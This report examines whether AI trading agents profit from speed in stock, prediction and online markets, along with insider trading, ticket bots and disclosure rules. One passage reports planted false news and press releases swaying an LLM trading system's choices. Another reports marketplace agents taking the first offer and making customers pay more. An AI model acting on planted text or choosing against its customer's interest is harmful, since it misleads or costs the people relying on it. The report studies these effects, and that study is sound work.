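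Wang mainly measured alpha, the part of a return not explained by movements in the whole market or in broad groups of shares, such as those of small or fast-growing companies. An agent that simply holds shares in a rising market makes money without any alpha. In 91 runs with six models, no agent had an alpha that Wang could distinguish from chance. In the median run, movements in the market and in those groups accounted for 78% of the return.

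A single run is also weak evidence of which model trades best. Two runs of the same model with different random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so luck could explain much of a ranking based on one run per model.

The agents responded to news by buying the shares with the most positive headlines, but those headlines had almost no relationship with returns over the next five days. For two of the models, removing the headlines or replacing them with another company's news did not reduce what the agents earned.

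If prices absorb news before an agent can trade, the agent might instead act before a scheduled announcement, or buy when investors have overreacted to bad news. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested both ideas on the same companies, comparing five models with simple strategies.

Buying shares ahead of each of 598 earnings announcements earned 0.18% per announcement after costs, almost all of it in 2020. The agents mostly made the same bet, and none reliably beat the simple strategies. The second test covered 409 days on which a share fell at least 3% after bad news. One agent, built on Google's Gemini, called nearly every fall an overreaction and bought after 96% of them. No agent chose better than buying after every fall.

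The only gains came from memorized training data. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of 59.2% of price reactions to earnings announcements from before its training cutoff, but only 53.3% of later ones. A Gemini-based agent that saw company names gained 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% afterwards, so a test on only the earlier period could have made it look skilled at trading.

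These are strong reasons to doubt reported profits from agents that trade shares in large companies on widely available news. They are weaker evidence about speed, because Wang found no measurable part of a headline's price move left an hour after publication, so an agent that waits until the next morning has no head start. The benchmark also used no models larger than mid-sized commercial ones, and it covered the kind of company that investors watch most closely.

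An agent must also earn enough to cover its running costs. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* that reasoning, tool use and repeated decisions all cost money. If deciding to trade $10,000 of shares uses $1 of computing, the trade has to earn an extra 0.01% to cover it. This cost is small for one trade but adds up for an agent that reconsiders its position every minute and seldom trades.

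### How AI can still create a head start

A trading firm can use a large model beforehand to train a small, fast model that reads news as it arrives, a method called distillation. The large model might label 100,000 old announcements as good or bad news, and the small model learns to give the same labels. The smaller models that lost money in the test by Kang and colleagues had no such training for their task, so their losses do not show that distillation would fail. Still, the losses are a reason for a firm to check how much of the large model's judgement the small one has kept.

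An agent can also write trading code in advance, so that high-frequency algorithms could use its ideas without waiting for its answers. The evening before an inflation report, the agent could study past reports and write a rule to sell bond futures if inflation is at least 0.2 percentage points above the forecast. Ordinary code would then carry out the rule within microseconds. AlphaAgent, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues survey, proposes trading signals as code, tests them and removes weak ones.

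Reading many documents at once may offer a longer head start. Suppose 5,000 companies file reports on the same day and a model needs 30 seconds to read each one. One copy would need almost 42 hours, while 500 copies would finish in five minutes. If nobody else opens a small company's report until the next day, the agent is a day ahead, even though it took 30 seconds to read the report.

An accounting professor interviewed by Singapore Management University expects prices to reflect information buried in financial statements sooner when people use ChatGPT this way. The professor says this holds while relatively few people trade on its answers, and doubts whether markets would still benefit if everyone did. Each reader's head start would also shrink as others searched the same documents. Wang's tests and those by Feng and colleagues covered large, heavily traded companies, so they don't measure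 how much traders could make from neglected ones.

### Companies write for machine readers

Companies know that software reads their reports, and some have changed how they write. The best evidence, which predates ChatGPT, comes from a 2023 study by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang. They used the SEC's download records to estimate how many of a company's readers were machines, and found that companies that could expect more machine readers produced reports that were easier for software to process.

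The companies also changed their wording. In 2011, the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial reports, and many programs began using it to measure a report's tone. Afterwards, companies with many machine readers cut back on those words more than companies with few. They made no similar change to negative words from an older, general list. This suggests they were writing for the software, because an effort to sound more cheerful to people should have reduced their use of words from both lists.

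A language model considers whole sentences, so avoiding particular words should mislead it less. But a false or one-sided account can still mislead it. Feng and colleagues inserted misleading items into the news their trading system read. Planted facts changed the system's treatment of shares near the cutoff for its portfolio in 22.5% of the attacked cases, and planted press releases did so in 31.5%. Fixed limits in the code stopped the text from having a larger effect. A faster agent therefore gains nothing from reading misleading text first, and it may trade on that text before anyone corrects the error.

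### What trading firms use today

Trading firms now use AI widely, but mostly with people in charge. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports on a survey that found nearly half of firms had put generative AI into everyday use, but that its autonomy remained limited. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, describes large US banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management, though an agent can work on a trading desk without choosing what to buy.

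AI agents appeal to fund managers largely because they can cover so much material. In *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, Mannix (2026) presents agents as a way to help human managers analyse investments, risks and portfolio choices at scale. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, Lyudvig (2026) interviews the deputy chief investment officer of Acadian, an asset manager, about using AI to carry out trades under human oversight.

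Professional traders do not expect agents to replace them soon. They cite the danger of an agent acting outside its instructions and the value of relationships between people, St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. Traders have an interest in believing this, but the delays and weak test results give their view some support. Some small investors already let agents trade for them. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena.

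Public accounts of the fastest systems are probably incomplete, because a firm with a profitable way of using AI to read news has good reason to keep it secret. Competitors who copied the method would reduce the firm's profit.

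## How do agents profit in prediction markets and online marketplaces?

AI agents have more time to act on new information in prediction markets and online marketplaces than on stock exchanges, because prices can stay out of date for seconds or even minutes and the other side of the trade is often a person. A small group of very active traders makes most of the profit in prediction markets, and many of them probably use software. There is much less evidence that agents built on language models are profitable, and they lost money in a test with real funds in early 2026.

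### Why slow markets suit agents

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 60%. Two of the best-known venues are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers before recording the trades, so the race to trade first is more like the race on an exchange than a contest over the order of blockchain transactions.

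Most of these contracts attract little trading. Among the 764,000 Polymarket events covered by *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the busiest 1% account for 64% of the volume. A large trading firm gains little by building a fast system for a contract on which it could make $50. An agent can watch thousands of such contracts cheaply, and if nobody else checks one of them for five minutes, the several seconds the agent needs to decide hardly matter.

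Thin markets also cost more to trade in. Dubach, in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, found much wider spreads on Polymarket's low-probability outcomes, so an agent that accepts posted prices there needs a bigger advantage to profit. Agents may also soon face faster rivals, since trading firms such as Jane Street and Hudson River Trading have become active on Kalshi, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026).

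### Buying after the result is known

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill passes the Senate tonight. Before the vote ends, someone offers to sell 500 contracts at 70 cents each. The bill passes, and two seconds later a bot that follows the official count buys all 500 for $350. The contracts pay out $500, so the bot makes $150 before fees. The seller loses the same amount because they didn't withdraw the outdated offer in time.

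On Polymarket's short-term crypto contracts, the price takes about ten seconds after the close to converge on the result, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). A language model could trade in that time, but ordinary code would trade first unless the result came as prose, such as a court ruling.

People keep trading long after many results are known. Wired found that over $600 million in Polymarket election trades took place after the races had ended (Slashdot, *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended*, 2026). The total does not show how much anyone earned, because a contract bought at 99.5 cents after the result makes a profit of only half a cent.

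Even an agent that buys after the news is out takes some risk, because the contract's official result can differ from what the news seems to imply. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but Polymarket's rules allowed only one winner. An agent that read "Carlsen is champion" and immediately bet on him could have lost its money, so agents have to read the contract's rules as carefully as the news.

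Bots can also profit before an event is over. Polymarket has contracts that pay $1 if bitcoin's price rises over a 15-minute period. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* describes how bots compared Polymarket's odds with bitcoin's price on large crypto exchanges. If a jump in that price raises the chance of a payout from 50% to 60%, a bot that can still buy at 50 cents gains 10 cents per contract on average. This is latency arbitrage, as in the London races for stale quotes, but the bots have more time to act.

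### Arbitrage that needs no news

A trader can also profit from inconsistent prices, without early news or any other knowledge of the event. If three candidates are the only possible winners and contracts on them cost 50, 30 and 15 cents, buying one of each costs 95 cents and pays $1 whoever wins. Speed still helps because other traders can see the same gap.

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made $39.6 million this way on Polymarket. They used the public record of about 86 million bids in markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. After dropping bids below $2, they grouped trades that each account made within roughly an hour of one another and checked whether the account had bought or sold a full set of outcomes at a price that guaranteed a profit.

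About $10.6 million came from buying or selling both "yes" and "no" on the same question. Another $29.0 million came from markets with several possible outcomes, mostly from buying "no" on every outcome. With three candidates, two of the "no" contracts must pay $1 each, so a full set bought for $1.93 returns $2.

The most successful account made $2.0 million over 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts together made 21% of the total. Saguillo and colleagues describe some of the largest accounts as bot-like because they traded so often, but did not measure how much of the profit went to bots. The total probably includes profit from some trades that carried risk. For example, a trader can buy "yes" at 40 cents and, within an hour, buy "no" at 45 cents after good news pushes up the price of "yes". The two contracts together guarantee a profit, but the trader could have lost money before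 buying the second.

Language models could help find contradictions between separate markets, such as one on who wins an election and another on the winning margin. Saguillo and colleagues had a DeepSeek model compare 46,360 pairs of US election markets. An automatic check of its answers left 374 pairs, and people confirmed only 13 of them. Traders had made less than $100,000 from those pairs, so the kind of arbitrage that most needs a language model earned little in this period.

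### Who wins and who loses

On Kalshi, the most active traders make money and everyone else loses on average. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports the following after-fee results for Kalshi's election markets.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of money traded | Gain or loss per $100 traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −$55.90 |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −$9.60 |
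| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −$9.50 |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −$1.60 |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +$1.50 |

Anyone who has made more than 5,000 trades is either watching the market almost constantly or using an algorithm. The top group's earnings therefore give a rough idea of what automated traders earn, but the group also includes people who trade manually.

Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) concludes that professional traders made most of the profits. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts made 91% of the profits from bets on the November 2026 US midterm elections, or about $23 million, while more than half of accounts lost money. But people who bet more also tend to win more in dollars. Across Polymarket as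 a whole, the top 1% of accounts put up 79.2% of the money, so concentrated profits alone are weak evidence that the winners got information first.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examines one day's trading in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts, dividing 15,134 accounts according to how they posted prices. Persistent market makers gained $45,300 after fees, while ordinary traders lost $66,700. In the London races, by contrast, market makers lost money to faster traders.

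The market makers earned less than 9% of their profit from buying and selling before the contracts ended, and the rest from holding contracts that paid out. That could mean they had faster price data or better forecasts, or that ordinary traders accepted bad prices. Other research supports the last explanation. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much on average, as bets on outsiders do in horse racing. A patient seller can profit from this without being quick.

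Agents built on language models have done worse than these professionals. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tested a group of models that traded with real money from 9 February to 9 March 2026. They lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. On Polymarket the models searched for markets themselves, which may have helped them avoid bad bets, though prices there may also have been more favourable. The test lasted only a month, and newer models have since replaced these. Still, the results show that access to a slow market is not enough to make an agent profitable.

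### Insider trading

Early access to information can be worth much more than a few seconds' head start. On 23 April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about the US operation in Venezuela that January to make about $409,881 on 13 Polymarket trades. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), this was the first US federal indictment for insider trading in a prediction market.

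Researchers have looked for similar trades in Polymarket's records. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that traders made about $143 million in anomalous profits over two years. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that flagged 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts for possible trading on non-public information. Both results come from statistical screens, which can flag lucky or skilful traders as well as insiders.

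Bots can profit from inside information by copying insiders' bets. Because Polymarket's trades are public, a bot can look for a new account that suddenly makes a large bet on an unlikely event, and place the same bet. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) warns that armed forces and intelligence agencies could watch for the same bets. It examined 12,355 accounts that had bet on unlikely outcomes and classed 760 as bots and 556 as potential insiders. In markets on military events, it found 152 suspicious accounts.

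### What changed in 2026

According to its changelog, Polymarket first charged a fee for trading against posted prices on 5 January 2026, in its 15-minute crypto markets. The fee is highest when a contract costs 50 cents, where it is 0.78 cents, or 1.56% of the price. In the bitcoin example above, it would cut the bot's average gain from 10 cents to 9.22 cents, so it discourages trading on small price gaps but not on large ones. Slower traders who trade at posted prices also pay the fee.

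Polymarket uses the fees from its 15-minute crypto markets to make daily payments to traders whose posted offers others accept, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets*. It extended the fees to new crypto markets of every length from 6 March and to most other subjects on 30 March, but left markets on geopolitics and world events free.

Polymarket also changed its speed bump, a short delay on orders that would trade against a posted price. The delay gives whoever posted the price a moment to withdraw it. Since 5 June, traders betting on whether a crypto or financial price will rise or fall have not been able to cancel an order during its 250-millisecond delay. Previously, a bot could place an order, watch the market for a quarter of a second and cancel if the price moved the wrong way. However, Polymarket also quietly removed a half-second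 delay, according to market observers cited in an article on the website of MEXC, a crypto exchange.

The trading blogger casatrick describes a third change in *"TWAP Fixes Latency" Is a Half-Truth That Will Cost Bot Traders Money*. From 7 August, the crypto contracts settled on an average price over 30 or 60 seconds instead of the price at a single moment. This makes it harder to change the result by pushing the price in the last second, but bots can still race to trade on a price change before the averaging begins.

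US regulators have focused on who trades and which contracts exchanges may offer. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers contracts on regulated exchanges (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*). On 23 November, the CFTC approved a reporting rule (CoinLab, 2026, *CFTC finalizes event-contract reporting rule, ends no-action relief*). The rule takes effect on 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*), which should help investigators find one person behind several accounts.

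As concern about insider trading grew, PYMNTS reported that Kalshi also planned to make some users disclose more about themselves. On 4 December, the CFTC approved a rule on how it will judge contracts about war, terrorism, gaming and unlawful acts, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). If the CFTC blocks a contract on a military operation, insiders lose one way to profit from the operation. Neither CFTC rule limits how quickly a bot may trade on public news.

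### When a buying agent takes the first offer

In an online marketplace, a seller can gain an advantage by answering a customer first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested how much this matters when AI agents represent both sides. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors.

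A customer's agent searched for businesses and sent them messages. The businesses' agents replied with offers, and the customer's agent paid for one. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. An order that lacked any of these was worth nothing to the customer, and the agent had instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the open Qwen family. All of them favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some tests. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

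The leading models did not favour businesses at the top of the search results, so any advantage came from when an offer arrived. Suppose one restaurant offers a suitable meal for $14 after one second, and another offers the same meal for $10 after five. An agent that accepts the first offer makes its customer pay $4 more. The second restaurant would then gain more from replying faster than from lowering its price, and businesses could spend money on speed instead of on better food.

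This test did not measure how much customers lost through the agents' choices, but another experiment gives some idea. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that taking early offers contributed, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

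Newer models may compare offers more carefully, and agents in a real market could learn from bad purchases, which these agents could not do. Customers can also have their agents wait for several offers before paying, a remedy that a market maker with a stale quote lacks. A few seconds' delay matters little when someone is ordering dinner or hiring a contractor, but it can matter a great deal when tickets are about to sell out.

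### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

Ticket resellers have long used bots to buy seats before fans can reach the checkout. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to bypass the technical controls ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep queues in order. Reselling tickets obtained that way is also illegal if the reseller took part in the bypass or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the law.

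The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers who agreed to pay $3.7 million. In August 2025, it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to avoid purchase limits. According to the complaint, the company spent nearly $57 million on about 380,000 tickets in 14 months.

Despite its name, the Act does not ban bots or set a maximum speed. An AI agent can wait in the queue and buy the permitted two tickets in half a second without breaking it, but an agent that opens ten accounts to buy 20 tickets probably does break it, as would a person who did the same by hand. This approach works only if sellers set limits and enforce them. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that the companies knowingly let brokers exceed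 ticket limits and profited from the resales.

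## What do equal-access disclosure rules require, and do they deliver equal access?

Companies and governments decide when to release their own news, so they can give someone a head start of hours or days, far more than any faster machine could gain. Equal-access rules are meant to prevent such head starts. US companies may not tell selected investors important news before they tell the public, and companies in the EU and Britain must also publish such news promptly. The US rule appears to have reduced private tips, but neither approach ensures that a published document reaches everyone at the same time.

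### What the US rule requires

By the late 1990s, many US companies were warning favoured analysts and fund managers about coming results before telling anyone else. This selective disclosure let the recipients sell before the price fell. In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure, the SEC objected that these investors profited from their access to company insiders rather than from skill or effort. Managers could also use information to reward analysts who wrote favourable reports, and some companies reportedly shut critical analysts out of calls. Nearly 6,000 people and organisations commented on the proposed rule, most of them individual investors who supported it. The rule took effect on 23 October 2000.

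The rule binds most companies that report to the SEC, but not foreign governments or most foreign companies. Senior officials and other staff who regularly deal with investors may not give material non-public information only to brokers, investment advisers or funds, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The rule does not cover conversations with journalists, customers, suppliers and regulators.

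Information is material if it would quite probably matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to buy or sell. It is non-public until the company makes it available to investors generally. The SEC declined to write a fixed list of material facts, but it advised companies to take particular care over earnings, mergers, new products and changes of management. Even confirming a forecast can break the rule. If analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share and a finance director privately tells one of them that $1.00 looks right, that analyst has learned something valuable.

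Companies may still give analysts minor facts in private. An analyst might learn how many delivery vans a retailer has added, combine the number with public data and work out that sales are rising. The retailer has broken no rule if the number was immaterial by itself. An AI agent that pieces together thousands of small facts benefits from the same allowance.

Under Regulation Fair Disclosure, if an official knowingly or recklessly discloses material non-public information, the company must publish it simultaneously. After an accidental disclosure, the company must publish as soon as it reasonably can, and no later than 24 hours after a senior official realises what has happened or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If a regional manager accidentally tells a fund manager a sales figure at 10:00 on Tuesday and a senior official finds out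 at 11:00, the company may have until 11:00 on Wednesday to publish. That gives the fund manager a lead of up to 25 hours. Insider-trading law may forbid the fund manager from trading in that time, but the regulation does not, because it binds only the company.

### What counts as public release

A company can publish through an SEC filing or any other method that it reasonably expects to reach the public broadly. For planned news such as quarterly results, the SEC suggested issuing a press release, giving notice of a conference call and then letting anyone listen. In 2000, the SEC did not consider a post on the company's own website sufficient, but expected this might change for widely followed companies.

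In July 2012, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. The SEC investigated the post but did not bring a case. In an April 2013 report, it allowed companies to release news on social media if they had told investors which accounts to follow. An investor with shares in 40 companies may therefore have to follow dozens of accounts, which is much easier for a program than for a person.

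The rule allows companies to share nonpublic information with lawyers, bankers and accountants who owe them a duty of confidence, and with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. It also exempts most communications about registered share offerings. An exemption for credit-rating agencies ended in 2010. The SEC can seek fines or court orders against companies and responsible individuals, but investors cannot sue for securities fraud solely because a company broke the rule. The SEC set this limit because many companies and securities firms had warned that fear of legal action would make companies disclose less.

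### The duty to publish in the EU and Britain

Regulation Fair Disclosure does not by itself require a company to publish information it has kept to itself. Other US rules require regular reports and prompt filings about certain events, but many developments fall outside them. If a US company's sales run 20% below expectations in the middle of a quarter, it can often wait until its next results to disclose the shortfall, as long as it tells no outside investor before then.

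A company in the EU or Britain would usually have to issue a profit warning. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires companies to publish inside information as soon as possible if it directly concerns them. Inside information is precise, non-public and likely to have a significant effect on the price of a company's securities. A company may delay publication to protect a legitimate interest, such as unfinished merger talks, but only while it can keep the information secret. If it tells an outsider who has no duty of confidentiality, it must publish the information at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was accidental, much as in the United States.

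Britain kept a version of this law when it left the EU. According to Hill Dickinson's *FCA’s spotlight on delayed disclosure of inside information*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has reminded companies of these duties and found some of the longest delays in disclosing news about mergers, acquisitions and disposals.

Prompt publication leaves less time for a secret to leak, but it also means that important news can appear at any time in the working day, whereas everyone can know in advance when scheduled results are due. A program that monitors every announcement will detect the news at once, while an investor with a job may not find out until the evening.

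In June 2026, the EU stopped requiring companies to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process such as a merger. They now have to publish only its outcome. This change does not apply in Britain. In August, the FCA warned companies about vague or exaggerated announcements that read like marketing, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Primary Market Bulletin 65 on UK equity markets and inside information* (2026).

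The US SEC proposed rules on semiannual reporting in May 2026. Its chair, Paul Atkins, said companies would still decide how often to release earnings and hold earnings calls (Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*). If companies published less often, their managers would know more than the public for longer, so the ban on selective disclosure would matter more.

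### Did the US rule work?

Selective disclosure happens in private, so researchers have to look for its effects. If analysts receive fewer tips, their published opinions should move share prices less. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, found that the price impact of analysts' forecasts and recommendations was 28% smaller after the rule took effect. This is good evidence that private tips declined, although technology shares were also collapsing at the time and US exchanges were switching from pricing in fractions of a dollar to pricing in cents.

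Companies generally kept sharing information after Regulation FD took effect, though some critics had predicted they would stop. In *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (2003), Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang found that companies issued more public forecasts and that share prices ahead of earnings announcements reflected the coming results at least as well as they had before the rule.

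Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that small companies lost analyst coverage and had to offer investors higher returns to raise money after the rule took effect. A likely reason is that private access had made it worthwhile for analysts to follow companies that few people traded. Large companies have plenty of analysts with or without such access.

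Private meetings between investors and managers remain legal, and investors can still gain from them. Solomon and Soltes (*What Are We Meeting For?*, 2015) examined records of every private meeting between investors and the senior managers of one company on the New York Stock Exchange. Investors who attended made better-informed trades, and the advantage was concentrated among hedge funds. The managers may have disclosed nothing material, since a skilled investor can learn from immaterial answers, but only some investors can get such a meeting.

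### When subscribers received filings first

A US company can meet its disclosure duty by filing a report through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system. In 2014, researchers discovered that a contractor was sending filings to about 40 paying subscribers, often before the filings appeared on the public website. The companies had complied with the rule, and the delay arose in the SEC's system.

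*Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) found that subscribers received most reports of insiders' trades before the reports reached the SEC's website, and that prices moved before then too. IR Impact's *Fast traders receive SEC filings ‘10 seconds early’* (2014) reported that the sample included more than 18,000 filings and that subscribers' lead ranged from zero to more than a minute.

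Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014), in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, covered many more kinds of filing. They subscribed to the feed and wrote software to record when each filing arrived at each destination. Their main sample contained 42,619 filings by listed companies between 25 June and 15 October 2014. The feed's median lead was 26 seconds, and for a quarter of filings it was almost three minutes or longer.

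In most cases nobody traded during the gap, either because the shares rarely traded or because the gap was too short. Only 3,394 filings had at least one trade during the gap, and their median gap was 151 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for filings without a trade.

Among the filings with trades, each extra 100 seconds of lead was associated with a further price move of 6 to 9 basis points in the direction of the news, or $600 to $900 on a $1 million position. For news that moved the share price by more than 2% by the next day's close, the figure was about 25 basis points, or $2,500. These are upper estimates of a trader's gain, because Jackson and colleagues used the later price to judge whether news was good or bad, while a subscriber had to decide from the document alone.

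Trading jumped to about ten times its normal level in the first second after subscribers received a filing. But prices moved little for the next 100 seconds or so, and took five to six minutes to reflect half of the news. Jackson and colleagues suggest that traders needed time to interpret the documents, or that market makers were slow to notice that better-informed traders were active. An insider's purchase or sale is easier to interpret, which may explain why Rogers and colleagues saw a quicker response. Traders using a language model that can read a filing in seconds could gain more from a 26-second lead today than most traders could in 2014.

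The late readers may also have paid too much. When the lead exceeded 100 seconds, about 20% to 30% of the price move after public release reversed over the next four days, but there was no such reversal after shorter leads. With a long lead, early readers might push a share from $100 to $101. Public investors then see the filing, treat all the news in it as new and push the price to $105, after which it slips back to $104. Anyone who bought at $105 has lost a dollar because the $101 price already reflected part of the news.

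The SEC initially maintained that subscribers and the public received filings at the same time. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the gap, subscribers' average lead fell from 35 seconds on a Tuesday to 2.5 seconds that Friday, according to *More on "EDGAR Dissemination"* (2014). In December, the magazine *CFO* reported, SEC chair Mary Jo White promised that filings would reach the website before they reached subscribers.

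After the press coverage, some traders apparently turned to an SEC file server, from which Jackson and colleagues had also been able to get filings early. The server had never rejected the researchers' requests for lack of capacity before the coverage, but afterward it often did because the maximum of 50 users had already connected.

### Official statistics and press lock-ups

Governments publish inflation, employment and similar figures at a fixed second because getting them even slightly early could be worth a lot of money. To help journalists report the figures accurately, some agencies have used a press lock-up. Reporters enter a closed room, typically half an hour before the release, and write their stories with no connection to the outside. Officials restore the connection at the release time, and the stories go out.

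A lock-up gives reporters time to read without letting them publish early. But it also lets them send out a finished story or a computer-readable set of figures at the moment the public first sees the raw document. News agencies could sell that faster service to traders. The US Department of Labor closed its lock-up in 2020. In Britain, ministers and officials could see some of the statistics office's figures a day before release, until the office ended that access in July 2017.

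Traders sometimes seem to know official news in advance. In *Can Information Be Locked Up?* (2016), Bernile, Hu and Tang studied trading in US share-index futures while journalists held embargoed news of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Orders leaned in the direction of the coming surprise and helped predict how the market would react. The researchers found no such pattern before the embargo began, nor during lock-ups for employment, producer-price and economic-growth figures. The timing makes a leak of the embargoed news plausible, but it does not identify a source.

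Kurov, Sancetta, Strasser and Wolfe (2019), in *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, studied 21 market-moving announcements, some of them from private organisations. For seven of these, prices began moving in the right direction about 30 minutes before the release, and about half of the total price adjustment came before it. Either leaks or good forecasting could explain this. A fund that buys data on card payments might predict retail sales without seeing the official figure, and a stricter release timetable would not remove that advantage.

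An agency can also miss its own release time. In August 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a revision to its employment figures about half an hour late. Several banks telephoned and got the number before it appeared on the website.

### Documents that programs found early

A scheduled release gives equal access only if nobody can open the document early. Twitter planned to release its results after the stock market closed at 16:00 on 28 April 2015. Business Insider's *Here's how a no-name company found Twitter's earnings announcement early* (2015) reports that Selerity, a company that searches for market-moving news, posted the results on Twitter at 15:07. Selerity's clients included banks, hedge funds and trading firms.

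Selerity's software had found the press release on Twitter's investor-relations website, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq snafu leads to Twitter earnings leak*. The Nasdaq business that ran the site had accidentally made an early version accessible. Revenue had missed expectations. The shares fell 4% before the exchange halted trading in them and were down more than 20% when trading resumed, Fortune (2015) reported. Selerity posted the news publicly, so ordinary investors could see it too, but another company could have sent it only to paying clients.

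The early opening of the OBR's Budget forecast in November 2025 involved a more persistent search. The OBR's first investigation counted 44 failed attempts to open the file on the morning of the Budget. Fuller records, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) obtained later, show 534 failed attempts, starting at 15:22 the previous day. NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) attributes 520 of them to some kind of automation, which tried the expected address every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time.

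One of the internet addresses behind those automated attempts made the first complete download, at 11:35:17. The logs record only 13 successful downloads by 11:41, when Reuters published its first alert, and more than 20,000 by 12:07. The OBR struggled to withdraw the file because a network of other computers held copies and kept serving them. The first investigation found only 43 downloads, but the NCSC later found at least 24,701.

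The program only had to guess the file's address. A setting on the OBR's website that let people open PDF files in their browsers also exposed each file's direct address. The NCSC also found 16 early requests for the March 2025 forecast and could not check older ones because the logs no longer existed.

Traders who got the Budget forecast early could still lose money. The pound rose from $1.3155 to $1.3200 and then fell to $1.3125, according to investingLive (2025). A trader who bought £10 million at the start and sold at the peak would have made $45,000, but one who held until the low would have lost $30,000.

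A program can open such a file, but it is less clear whether the file is legally public. Under the standard the SEC set in 2000, a page that almost nobody knows about is not a broad release. But Regulation Fair Disclosure places its duties on the company, so it does not forbid a stranger from finding the page and trading. British law gives the finder more reason to be careful, because its ban on insider dealing covers anyone who knows, or ought to know, that they hold inside information, however they got it.

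In December 2025, the FCA (2025) told Parliament that it had not opened an enforcement investigation into the events around the Budget. It reviewed the OBR's and NCSC's findings and later said it had found no basis for further action over market abuse, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from FCA on information handling, dated 6 July 2026* (2026).

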